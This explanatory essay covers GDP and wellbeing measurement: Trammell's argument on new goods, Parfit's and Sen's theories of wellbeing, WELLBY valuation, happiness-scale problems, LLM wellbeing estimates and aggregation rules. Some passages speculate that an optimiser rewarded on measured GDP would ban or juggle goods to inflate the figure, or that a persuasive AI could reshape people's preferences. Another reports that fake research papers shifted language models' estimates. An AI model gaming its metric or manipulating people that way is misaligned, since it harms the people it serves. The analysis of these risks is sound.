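Trammell accepts that GDP tracks prosperity closely between countries and over time, as the evidence in the previous section suggests. Someone about to live in a random country, or in a random decade of one country's history, should almost always hope for one with higher GDP. But he denies that we can infer much from this about which of several possible futures is better. If people were about to learn from a 2046 phone call which of two futures had come about, he argues, they should often hope for the one with slower growth.

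He shows how both can be true with a longer list of goods. Food grows by 5 per cent a year, string quartets by half that, haircuts by a third of it, and so on. If an economy invents n goods, its long-run growth rate is (5/n) per cent a year, which is 1 per cent with five goods and 0.5 per cent with ten. Each new good makes people better off but slows GDP growth, so the possible futures with faster growth are always the less prosperous ones.

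Nobody comparing countries or years in that world would notice this. At any given time, countries with higher GDP can afford more of the goods available. Over a few years, GDP and prosperity fall together in recessions and recover together. Over centuries, both rise because people keep inventing goods and making more of the old ones. All three comparisons would show a strong positive correlation between GDP and prosperity, but that correlation wouldn't help anyone choose between technologies.

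The example depends on output of newer goods growing more slowly, and Trammell admits that output of many newer goods, such as semiconductors, grows faster. He gives two reasons why variety could still slow growth. Researchers may have to spread their effort over more goods. Suppose they can raise productivity by 5 per cent a year when they all work on one good. If they divide their effort evenly among n goods, and progress on one doesn't help with another, they can raise productivity by only 5/n per cent a year for each good. Producers also learn by producing, and they make new goods in small quantities at first, so output of a new good may rise more slowly than output of an established one.

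Faster technological progress doesn't necessarily fix this. Trammell constructs a model in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but measured growth stays constant. He compares these goods to *The Canterbury Tales*. Anyone can open as many free digital copies as they like, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. By the time a good in his model becomes unlimited, its share of spending is zero, so it adds nothing to measured growth.

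He applies the argument to an economy in which robots produce everything, including more robots. He thinks growth in such an economy could plausibly be millions of times faster than today, or slower. He also sees about a one-in-three chance that a good in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or "the human touch", would hold growth down permanently. Overall, he gives even odds that growth will peak at no more than about ten times its current rate.

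### How strong the argument is

General defences of GDP don't answer Trammell's point. The Cato Institute calls GDP "a pretty darn good baseline" for living standards because it mirrors many other things people care about. This defence rests on correlations across countries and periods, which Trammell accepts. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* takes Trammell's work with Jones as a sign that GDP may understate the benefits of rapid innovation. Trammell makes a similar case in an abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), where he argues that economists' models typically understate the benefits of growth because they leave out new products.

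A stronger reply is that people may always want more of something that producers can expand quickly, such as energy or living space. That good would then keep a large share of spending, and measured growth would stay high. The quartet example works because enjoyment of food has a limit. Nobody knows what people will want when they are a thousand times richer, so it is uncertain how much measured growth would slow.

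Trammell doesn't estimate how strongly GDP and prosperity are linked across possible futures. To do so, he would need to assign probabilities to the ways technology could develop, and he thinks agreement on those probabilities is next to impossible. His examples prove that GDP and prosperity can diverge, but his view that they are only weakly linked is a judgement about which futures are likely.

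### What an optimiser would do about new goods

Trammell remarks that banning string quartets would raise growth. So would banning human labour or the renting of beaches, if their scarcity were holding growth down. He doesn't discuss a system told to maximise measured growth, but his examples suggest that a powerful optimiser of long-run growth would look for such bans, though no one has observed this. It would allow new goods that grow quickly but block any likely to grow more slowly than average, however much people wanted them. It would also direct research towards making more of what already exists.

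An optimiser told to maximise GDP by a certain date might delay slow-growing goods instead of banning them. In the calculation above, introducing music after food has become plentiful leads to a measured GDP more than nine times as high as introducing it before. An optimiser could even expand food, introduce music, cut food back to its original level and then withdraw the music. People would have exactly what they started with, but measured GDP would be more than nine times as high. A government would notice long before that, but an automated system rewarded only for measured GDP would have no incentive to stop.

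### Which repairs help

GDP-B would count much of the benefit of a new good when it first appears. This doesn't solve the problem in the quartet example, because people buy almost no quartets at first. Growth falls later, as spending shifts towards a slow-growing good, and GDP-B still weights goods by how much people spend on them or would pay for them. Adding household production has the same limitation. Jones and Klenow's measure accounts for leisure, length of life and inequality, but Trammell points out that it still uses real consumption and so shares its flaw.

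Statisticians could avoid shifting weights by using one year's prices forever, but they would then overvalue goods that later became abundant. Trammell imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. Measured at today's prices, the economy would have grown enormously, but people would gain only free juice at the beach.

Trammell and Jones try to avoid real consumption altogether. They begin with the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from how much extra pay workers require to accept a slightly higher risk of death. Dying means losing the rest of one's life, so this figure reflects how much people value their remaining years, including new goods, health, freedom and anything else they enjoy. But it is in dollars, and a dollar matters less to a richer person. Trammell and Jones correct for this with interest rates, which indicate how quickly the value of an extra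 dollar is falling. Their formula is:

growth in lifetime utility = growth in the value of a statistical life + rate of time preference − interest rate

In preliminary slides, Trammell and Jones estimate that the value of a statistical life in the United States rose by 6 per cent a year from 1940 to 2024, without adjusting for inflation. With time preference (how much people favour the present over the future) at 1 per cent and an average interest rate of 4.7 per cent, this implies that lifetime utility rose by 2.3 per cent a year. By the same calculation, it fell by 0.5 per cent a year after 1980, even though American life expectancy and incomes both rose.

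In principle, this measure handles string quartets correctly, because a good that makes life more worth living raises the value people place on staying alive. In practice, the result depends heavily on the interest rate used. In the later paper, Trammell and Jones estimate that lifetime utility in the United States has risen more than fivefold since 1940. If the correct interest rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, the same method implies that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half.

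## Why wellbeing is hard to define and measure

GDP can rise while nobody becomes better off, so a government or an AI developer might aim at wellbeing directly. It would have to decide what wellbeing is, which philosophers still dispute, and then find a way to measure it.

### Pleasure

Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three kinds in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

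Hedonists have trouble accounting for people who knowingly turn down pleasure. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. Euphoria is more pleasant, so a simple hedonist has to conclude that Freud made his last days worse. Parfit describes a version of hedonism that avoids this conclusion. Under preference-hedonism, one experience is better than another if the person prefers it. This version also explains why experiences as different as quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy both count as pleasures, since people want both while they are having them.

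Preference-hedonists count only what a person can notice. Suppose a woman's closest friends secretly despise her and she never finds out. Her experiences are the same as if the friendships were real, so a hedonist has to say her life goes just as well. The best reply is probably that deceived people usually do find out, and that our intuitions about the imaginary case come from real ones. That reply is weaker when an optimiser is in charge, because the optimiser could make sure nobody found out. If its objective were pleasure, it would produce pleasant experiences in the easiest way, whether or not they matched reality. Robert Nozick's experience machine is the extreme case.

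### Satisfied desires

A desire theorist can say that the false friends harm the woman because she wants real ones. But a theory that counts every desire includes some that seem irrelevant to a person's wellbeing. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who appears to have a fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. It is implausible that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, so he turns to a version of the theory that counts only desires about one's own life, which he calls the Success Theory.

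Success Theory counts only people's desires about their own lives, and it isn't always clear which desires those are. Parfit's example is an exiled father who can never hear from his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, a Success Theorist should say that the father's life has gone no worse, because his wish for their safety was about their lives. If their lives fall apart because of how he raised them, a Success Theorist should say that his life has gone worse, because he wanted to be a successful parent. An optimiser using this theory would have to make this distinction for every desire of every person.

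The hardest case for the Success Theory is someone whose informed preferences are bizarre. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Parfit adds that the man knows he could do great work in applied mathematics instead. If he still prefers the grass, a Success Theorist may have to accept that counting it is best for him. Defenders can reply that no real person who knew the facts would want such a life. Parfit finds this reply inadequate because anyone who admits that the theory would fail in the imagined case has already rejected it.

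### A list of goods

On an objective list theory, the man would be better off doing mathematics, and the woman is worse off for being deceived. Parfit's sample list of goods includes knowledge, rational activity, having children and being a good parent, and awareness of true beauty. His sample list of bad things includes being manipulated and losing one's liberty.

A person who has everything on the list and enjoys none of it is a difficult case for this theory. If a man has a fine education, a family and demanding work but finds all of it dreary, it is hard to believe that his life is going well for him. Parfit suggests a composite theory, in which knowledge or love is good for someone only if they also strongly want it, and pleasure in many other things has no value.

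An optimiser given the plain list would supply the goods on it even to people who didn't want them. It would also need weights for these goods, since gaining more knowledge may mean spending less time with one's children. Anything mistakenly left off the list would get no weight.

### What people are able to do

The economist Amartya Sen proposed judging people's lives by what they are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. A fasting person and a starving person may eat equally little, but only the fasting person could choose to eat. Capabilities also depend on more than income, since a wheelchair user may need much more money than her neighbour to get to work.

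An optimiser aiming at capabilities would widen people's real opportunities and let them choose how to live. It would be less likely to impose one idea of a good life on people, but it would need some way to compare sets of opportunities. If it only counted options, it would rank fifty more brands of toothpaste above a school. Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities with weights because he thought the people concerned should settle it by public discussion. He argued that they can often agree on which deprivations are worst without agreeing on a complete ranking. Such a partial ranking is enough for a parliament to work with, but not for an optimiser that needs a score for every option.

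### Adapting to hardship

Sen distrusted happiness and desire as measures of wellbeing, largely because people adapt to hardship. Someone with no prospect of schooling or decent work may stop wanting either and learn to take pleasure in small things. Philosophers call preferences shaped by hardship in this way adaptive preferences.

Parfit describes how a desire theorist could measure wellbeing by adding points for each fulfilled desire and subtracting points for each unfulfilled one. Suppose a woman has ten equally strong desires and can fulfil four of them, which gives her a score of −2. Persuading her to give up five of the desires she can't fulfil would raise her score to 3, and would probably cost much less than fulfilling them, but she would have gained nothing.

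People don't adapt to everything, and surveys do detect some lasting hardships. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which advises British officials on including wellbeing when they compare policies, reports that unemployed people rate their lives about half a point lower than people with jobs, and that the gap lasts as long as they are out of work. Mental illness also seems to lower life satisfaction permanently.

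Adapting to a loss isn't always a mistake. A climber who loses the use of her legs and takes up music may have a good life again. But her life satisfaction rating alone can't show whether she has found new things worth doing or has stopped expecting to find any, which matters a great deal for whether she needs help.

### Preferences that an optimiser can change

Parfit's most useful example for thinking about optimisers is an addictive drug. Someone injects you with it, and you then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire becomes painful only if it goes unfulfilled for an hour, the dose gives no pleasure, and you have a lifetime's supply. You would rather not be an addict, but this wish is much weaker than the craving.

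Suppose someone injects you with an addictive drug, and every day you have a craving of strength 10 and a wish not to be an addict of strength 2. If the craving is satisfied each time, adding up desires gives a net gain of 8 a day, which implies that the person who injected you has made you better off. Parfit rejects this conclusion. He also shows that ignoring unwanted desires doesn't solve the problem, because someone in agony would prefer not to have the desire for the pain to stop, and that desire obviously counts.

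His solution is to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of one. Both before and after the injection, you would prefer a life without the addiction, so the addiction is bad for you however strong the cravings are.

This works because the drug doesn't change your global preferences. A drug that changed those too, or a persuasive enough AI system, could make you glad to be an addict. Then you would prefer whichever life you ended up with. Parfit discusses this kind of conflict using the choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed in, he says, staying in gives him the better evening. This rule is sensible when nobody is manipulating him, but an optimiser could exploit it by producing whichever life it could make people gladdest to have.

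Counting only the preferences people had before the optimiser intervened would guard against manipulation, but it would also imply that a child who had never heard music could gain nothing by learning to love it. Separating education from manipulation requires judging which changes in preference are good, and desire theorists had hoped to avoid such judgements.

### Asking people how they are

Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile the things they do are, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. Other researchers sample moods from moment to moment, as Killingsworth did with smartphones.

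Choosing between these questions partly means choosing between theories of wellbeing. Average mood is close to what hedonists care about. A life satisfaction rating is closer to a global preference, because people judge their lives as a whole and can give weight to achievements that make their days unpleasant. A junior doctor might be exhausted most afternoons and still rate her life 9 out of 10. An optimiser scored on her mood would have a reason to get her out of medicine, while one scored on her life satisfaction would have a reason to keep her there. Her answers to either question wouldn't show whether someone was deceiving her.

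### The money value of a WELLBY

British officials use life satisfaction because they can convert it into money. Their unit is the WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. HM Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

The lower figure comes from health policy. The government valued a year of life in full health at £60,000 in 2014 prices, or £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems rate their lives at about 8, and the Treasury assumes that a life rated 1 is as bad as being dead. A healthy year is then worth seven WELLBYs:

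£70,158 ÷ (8 − 1) = £10,023

The upper figure is based on income. The economist Daniel Fujiwara estimated that life satisfaction, on a 0 to 10 scale, rises by 1.96 points for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of income. For someone on average earnings of £30,673, an extra pound therefore adds 1.96 ÷ 30,673 points, so a whole point is worth £15,649. The Treasury rounded both figures and took the midpoint.

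Both derivations depend on debatable numbers. A small British study put the point where life is no better than death at a rating of about 2. Using that value would raise the lower figure to £11,693. The Treasury chose 1 partly because far more people rate their lives at 2 or below than die by suicide.

The value of a WELLBY depends much more on the estimated effect of income. Fujiwara's coefficient implies that doubling someone's income adds about 1.4 points, while the World Happiness Report's figure for a doubling of GDP per head is 0.21. These are estimates of different things, but if the smaller one applied to personal income, a WELLBY would be worth about £101,000. The Treasury warns that its values are very sensitive to the effect of income.

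The monetary value placed on a WELLBY can decide whether a policy goes ahead. Suppose a programme costs £5,000 per person and raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, or 0.4 WELLBYs. Without discounting, the benefit is £5,200 at the central value of £13,000 per WELLBY, which is more than the programme costs. At the lower value of £10,000, the benefit is £4,000, which is less than it costs.

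The UK Treasury gives every point on the wellbeing scale the same value, so raising someone from 3 to 4 counts as much as raising someone from 7 to 8. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* background paper lists ease of use among the criteria for choosing a method. Equal steps are easy to use, but they may not match equal differences in how people feel.

### How numbering can decide a ranking

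Suppose a survey asks two groups whether they are not too happy, pretty happy or very happy, and scores the answers 1, 2 and 3. Everyone in group A answers 2. In group B, 60 per cent answer 1 and 40 per cent answer 3. Group A is happier on average, by 2.0 to 1.8.

But the survey established only the order of the answers. Scoring them 1, 2 and 4 preserves that order too, and the same answers then put group B ahead by 2.2 to 2.0. Group B leads whenever the top answer scores more than 3.5. The survey can't show which scoring is right, because it doesn't measure how much happier "very happy" people are than the others.

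Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that this problem affects almost the whole field. With three possible answers, we can be sure that group A is happier on average than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. The last condition is needed because, as Bond told Purdue University (2019), people who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are. Surveys of thousands of people practically always include some in each group who give each answer, so they don't meet these conditions.

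Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that this settles the ranking only if happiness is exactly equally spread out in both groups. Otherwise, stretching one end of the scale can reverse it. If a group has mean happiness μ and variance σ² on the original scale, one family of stretched scales gives it an average of:

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

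A larger c stretches the top of the scale more. Suppose group A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, while group B has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.4. Group A has the higher mean on the original scale, the means are equal when c is 1, and group B has the higher mean when c is greater than 1.

In their empirical appendix (2018), Bond and Lang tested whether nine well-known findings, including the Easterlin paradox, depend on how answers about happiness are scored. As Americans' incomes rose between 1973 and 2006, average happiness fell slightly on the usual assumptions, but happiness also became less spread out. If the scoring gives enough weight to differences between unhappy people, the relation between income and happiness turns positive. Whether the paradox holds in the United States therefore depends on the scoring, and choosing one is partly a moral decision about how much more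 it matters to relieve misery than to make contented people happier.

### Whether the answers predict behaviour

*The comparability of subjective scales*, published by the Happier Lives Institute, describes how economists gave up on measuring feelings and did not try again until the 1970s. The strongest evidence that they were right to try again is what people do after answering questions about how they feel.

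*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) uses about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed tens of thousands of people over time. The data cover 34 years in Germany, 25 in Britain and 20 in Australia, according to Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*. People who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave their job, partner or neighbourhood, or to go into hospital. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships* reports that people who rated their job satisfaction at 6 out of 7 had a 10 per cent chance of quitting. A single rating predicted behaviour better than a set of social and economic facts about the person.

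The relation was also close to a straight line, as each step down the scale added about the same amount to the chance of leaving. This would be a strange coincidence if people used the numbers arbitrarily. The straight line also counts against relabelling the top answer from 3 to 4, because that would bend it.

This doesn't fully answer Bond and Lang. The straight line shows that the steps on the scale are equal in happiness only if equal losses of happiness raise the chance of leaving by equal amounts, and we can't check that without another measure of happiness. People may put up with a bad job until it becomes unbearable, or because they have nowhere else to go. Kaiser says that he and Oswald don't know whether the pattern holds in low- and middle-income countries. Still, their evidence makes evenly spaced scores a reasonable starting point, and anyone who argues for a heavily stretched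 scale needs to justify it.

### Whether people keep to one scale

Even an evenly spaced scale is misleading if people use it differently. If men give higher ratings than women, they may be happier or they may have lower standards for calling themselves happy, and a three-point question can't distinguish the two. With four or more possible answers, Bond and Lang could test whether groups use the scale the same way, assuming that happiness follows a bell curve or one of its stretched versions. They rejected a shared scale in every case they tested, but those rejections could also occur because happiness has some other distribution.

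One person can also change scales over time. Suppose a woman answers 7 at age 30 and again at 40. She may have adapted, meaning that her life got better but she came to expect more and feels no happier. Or she may have rescaled, meaning that she feels happier but the best life she can imagine has also improved, so a 7 now stands for more than it did.

The distinction affects how to interpret Easterlin's finding that happiness ratings stay flat while economies grow. If rising aspirations cancel the gains, growth has failed to make people happier. But if people now need to be happier to give the same rating, growth may have made them happier without the surveys showing it. Researchers can look for this rescaling by asking people to rate a fixed description of somebody else's life at different times, or to rate their own past again on today's scale, although people don't always remember their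 past accurately.

### Language models as estimators

Surveys are expensive, and many countries run few of them. An AI system aiming at wellbeing would need to estimate it for people who had not been surveyed. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can produce a number for anyone.

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested four large language models on data from 1,000 people in each of 64 countries. They described each person's income, health, education, sense of freedom and other circumstances, and asked the model how satisfied that person was with life on a scale from 0 to 10. The models' average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary statistical regression. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to other people's answers from the same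 survey.

The pattern of errors is more worrying than their size. The models' estimates were least accurate for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. After adjustment for people's circumstances, countries' actual ratings ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the US rating. They underestimated how satisfied Mexicans and Colombians are and how dissatisfied Ethiopians are, even though the prompts named the country. Errors were generally larger in poorer countries with less internet access. The estimates also gave income about the same weight everywhere, although it matters more in poorer countries.

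In another experiment, the researchers gave the models fake research papers linking satisfaction to invented activities, such as listening to unicorn voices. Three of the four models then changed their predictions for activities the papers did not mention, with larger changes for activities whose wording was closer to that in the papers. Anyone who can influence the text given to such a model may therefore be able to shift its estimates of people's wellbeing.

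*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six newer models in September 2026 on 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. The models correctly predicted that satisfaction rises with income, though somewhat too steeply, and that poorer people's ratings vary more than richer people's. But their estimates for people at the same income level were 24 to 60 per cent less spread out than the real answers. Part of this shortfall may come from the task, since Powdthavee asked for each person's most likely answer, and regressions also understate the spread.

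When models' ratings vary too little, they hide the people who are worst off. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve around an average of 7. With the spread Powdthavee found in the human answers, about 8% of people would fall below 4. With the spread of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model whose answers varied least, about 0.03% would. The real distributions aren't bell curves, but Powdthavee found that the models often got the number of very dissatisfied people wrong.

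Naming a country doesn't guarantee good estimates for it either. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) compared two models' simulated answers with a survey of 30 European countries on 42 questions. Averaging the answers from neighbouring countries estimated a country's level better than the models did. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2025), the journal version of the 2025 test, concludes that model estimates should not replace people's own reports.

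## How wellbeing is added up across people and under risk

Even if philosophers agreed on what wellbeing is and a planner could measure everyone's exactly, "maximise wellbeing" would be an incomplete instruction. Most policies help some people and harm others, and some affect how many people will ever live. The instruction doesn't specify how to weigh these effects, or how large a risk of disaster to accept for the chance of a better outcome.

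### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities in 1955. He assumed that each person ranks risky prospects as expected utility theory requires. This means that each outcome can be given a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. He also assumed that society's ranking meets the same requirements, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. From these assumptions he proved that society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

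Suppose, for example, that a coin toss decides whether Ann gets a life with utility 10 and Ben gets one with utility 0, or the reverse. Each of them is indifferent between the toss and a certain 5, so society must be indifferent between the toss and giving them 5 each. If society is also impartial, it doesn't matter who gets the 10, so both results of the toss are equally good. Each result must then be exactly as good as 5 each, which means that only the total of 10 matters, however unequally it is divided.

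The impartiality in this example is an extra assumption. A planner who gave Ann's utility twice the weight of Ben's would still satisfy Harsanyi's original assumptions. To justify equal weights, the planner must be able to compare one person's utility with another's.

The main objection, which Amartya Sen pressed in the 1970s, is that the utilities in the proof only describe which gambles people prefer and need not measure wellbeing. Suppose a cautious woman is indifferent between a life with wellbeing 4 and a coin toss between lives with wellbeing 10 and 0. If the lives in the coin toss have utilities of 10 and 0, the life with wellbeing 4 has a utility of 5, so adding utilities is not the same as adding wellbeing. If everyone were this cautious, a planner could accept all of Harsanyi's assumptions and still give more weight to the wellbeing of people who have little of it. Defenders of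 Harsanyi reply that there is no separate scale of wellbeing, because a person's choices between gambles are the best evidence of how much better one life is than another.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's assumptions leave no room for fairness. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a kidney and only one is available. Giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it both end with one person alive and one dead, so an impartial planner who follows Harsanyi must treat the two choices as equally good. Most people think the coin toss is fairer. The usual reply is that unfair treatment is bad for Ben and should be counted as part of the outcome, but then the planner has to measure unfairness too.

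### Total, average and priority rules

Harsanyi's proof is about a fixed group of people, so it doesn't settle how many people there should be. Total wellbeing is 800 in a population of 100 people at wellbeing level 8, and 1,000 in a population of 1,000 people at level 1. A planner who maximises the total would choose the larger population, even though its members have much worse lives, while one who maximises the average would choose the smaller.

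The average rule has its own problems. If the planner averages over the people alive at a given time, the average rises whenever someone with below-average wellbeing dies. The rule can also favour creating people who suffer. If 100 people live in torment at a wellbeing level of −50, adding another 100 at −40 raises the average to −45.

Under a priority rule, a gain counts for more the worse off the person who receives it. One such rule adds the square roots of people's wellbeing. Suppose a planner can leave one person at 9 and another at 1, or put both at 4.5. The unequal outcome has the higher total, 10 against 9, but its square roots add up to 4, compared with about 4.24 for the equal outcome. The planner would therefore choose the equal outcome, giving up one point of total wellbeing to help the worse-off person. Unlike someone who values equality for its own sake, this planner sees no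 benefit in making the better-off person worse off if nobody else gains.

A priority rule can conflict with what everyone wants. Suppose each person can have either a guaranteed utility of 4.5 or an even chance of 10 or 0, decided by one coin toss for everybody. They all prefer the toss, which has an expected utility of 5. A planner who adds square roots of utility would refuse it, because each person's expected square root is 1.58 with the toss and 2.12 without it.

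Priority weighting doesn't settle the question of population size either. The square roots add up to about 283 for the 100 people at level 8 and 1,000 for the 1,000 people at level 1, so the larger population ranks higher, by a wider margin than under the total rule. The planner still has to decide whether to add the weighted figures or average them.

### The repugnant conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described the best-known problem with the total rule, which he called the repugnant conclusion. Under that rule, a population of ten billion people at wellbeing level 8 is worse than any population of more than eight trillion people at level 0.01, whose lives are barely worth living.

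The repugnant conclusion is hard to avoid even without the total rule, because a series of small, plausible steps leads to it. The first step adds 100 people at level 4 to a population of 100 people at level 8. The newcomers live in a distant place and have no effect on the original group. Their lives are worth living and nobody has lost anything, so adding them doesn't seem to make things worse. The second step puts everyone at 6.5, which looks like an improvement because it raises the total from 1,200 to 1,300 and removes the inequality. There are now 200 people at 6.5 instead of 100 people at 8. Repeating these steps enough times produces an enormous population with lives barely above zero.

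Some philosophers accept the conclusion. They point out that nobody can picture eight trillion lives, and that we probably imagine a life barely worth living as miserable, though by definition it contains more good than bad. Others hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so failing to create happy people harms no one. But this view has trouble explaining why it would be wrong to use up the world's resources. A policy that affects how everyone lives also affects who meets whom and which children are born. People born into a depleted world might never have existed under a better policy, so they can't say that the policy that depleted it made them worse off.

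Another response is to subtract a critical level from each person's wellbeing before adding it up. If that level is 2, the 100 people at level 8 contribute 6 points each, or 600 in all, while the 1,000 people at level 1 contribute −1 each, or −1,000 in all. This avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it implies that adding 100 people in torment at level −5, who contribute −700, is better than adding 1,000 people at level 1, whose lives are worth living.

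### Where to put zero

A planner using the total rule has to decide where to put zero on the wellbeing scale, the level at which a life is neither worth living nor worse than no life. In the comparison between 100 people at level 8 and 1,000 at level 1, moving zero up by slightly more than 0.22 points reverses the ranking. If zero is at a rating of 1, as the UK Treasury assumes, the totals are 700 and 0. If it is at 2, as a small British study estimates, they are 600 and −1,000.

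That range of uncertainty is large enough to change whether a planner wants a larger population at all. The position of zero matters when a policy adds people or puts lives at risk, because the planner must then compare living with not living. It makes no difference when comparing averages, or the totals of two populations of the same size. Extinction is a particular problem for the average rule, because the average wellbeing of nobody is undefined. An AI system given that rule would need a separate instruction for extinction.

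### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being who gets far more wellbeing from resources than anyone else. Suppose a unit of food adds 1 point to an ordinary person's wellbeing and 100 to the monster's, however much the monster has already eaten. A planner maximising total wellbeing would give the monster all the food and let everyone else starve. A planner maximising average wellbeing would do the same if the people who starved were still counted in the average.

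Parfit replied that nobody can imagine a life millions of times better than any human life, so we shouldn't put much trust in our intuitions about one. His reply is less reassuring if an optimiser can design minds to score highly on its measure of wellbeing. A priority rule gives some protection. A planner that adds up the square roots of everyone's wellbeing would stop taking a unit of food from someone at level 4 once the monster's wellbeing reached about 35,000, but the monster would still get a great deal of other people's food before then.

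### Diminishing returns

Real people aren't like the monster, because their wellbeing rises only with the logarithm of income, at least roughly. A simple sum of wellbeing therefore favours the poor without any priority rule. With natural logarithms, moving 1,000 dollars from someone with 100,000 to someone with 1,000 has these effects:

loss to the richer person = log(100,000) − log(99,000) ≈ 0.01

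gain to the poorer person = log(2,000) − log(1,000) ≈ 0.69

Total income is unchanged, so a planner who cared only about output would see no reason for the transfer. Total wellbeing rises by about 0.68. Even if some of the money were lost along the way, total wellbeing would rise as long as the poorer person received at least 11 of the 1,000 dollars. Transfers can also discourage people from working, so a planner maximising total wellbeing would stop redistributing when the lost output would reduce wellbeing by more than further transfers would raise it.

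Economists often use a more general formula for the utility of consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption, ū sets how much being alive is worth, and the curvature, γ, determines how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls. The poorer person gains about 69 times as much from the transfer as the richer person loses with logarithmic utility, and almost 5,000 times as much with a curvature of 2.

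Diminishing returns to money and priority for the worse off are separate reasons for helping the poor. Bostrom (2026) illustrates this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with a hundred-dollar bill. A poor person would usually benefit more from it than a rich person, but a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home might benefit just as much. Even then, a planner who gives priority to the worse off would give the bill to the poor person.

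### A gamble on extinction

The same curvature affects which risks are worth taking. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for the faster growth AI might bring. He bases the value of survival on the roughly $10 million at which Americans typically value the life of a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. That is $250,000 a year, about six times average consumption of $40,000.

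The following gamble is an illustration, much simpler than Jones's models. A new technology will either raise everyone's output and consumption tenfold or kill everyone. Today's consumption is 1, and extinction has a value of zero. If p is the probability of extinction, a planner maximising expected output accepts the gamble when:

(1 − p) × 10 ≥ 1

The planner therefore accepts any risk up to 90 per cent.

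With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life fixes ū at 6, so utility is 6 today and 6 + log 10, or about 8.30, after a tenfold rise. The planner accepts when:

(1 − p) × 8.30 ≥ 6

The highest acceptable risk is about 28 per cent. With a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and 6.9 after a tenfold rise in c. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13 per cent.

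| What the planner maximises | Value today | Value after a tenfold rise | Highest risk for a tenfold rise | Highest risk for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 1 | 10 | 90% | 99% |
| Logarithmic utility | 6 | 8.30 | 28% | 43% |
| Utility with curvature 2 | 6 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| Utility with curvature 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 7.6% | 7.7% |

With a curvature of 2, utility cannot exceed 7, however much people consume. Even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or about 14 per cent.

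The differences are larger if the gamble can be repeated. After one success, a planner with logarithmic utility would accept a risk of at most 22 per cent for another tenfold rise, and one with a curvature of 2 would accept only 1.3 per cent. A planner maximising expected output would accept up to 90 per cent every time. At a 50 per cent risk, expected output rises fivefold with each gamble, so this planner would keep going. After ten such gambles, humanity's chance of survival would be less than one in a thousand.

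The limits also depend on how much a year of life is worth. If a year of life were worth three times a year's consumption instead of six, the planner would accept up to 43 per cent with logarithmic utility and 23 per cent with a curvature of 2.

### Jones's model

In Jones's first model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but might cause extinction. To keep the calculation simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive immediately, and consumption then stays constant. Expected welfare is:

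e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

T is the number of years the AI runs, δ is the annual risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, c₀ is consumption today, N is the population and ρ is the discount rate. Population and discounting scale the gains and losses equally, so they don't affect the decision. Another year is worth the risk as long as:

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is 6 today and rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less to gain from further consumption. If growth is 10 per cent and the annual risk is 1 per cent, society should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

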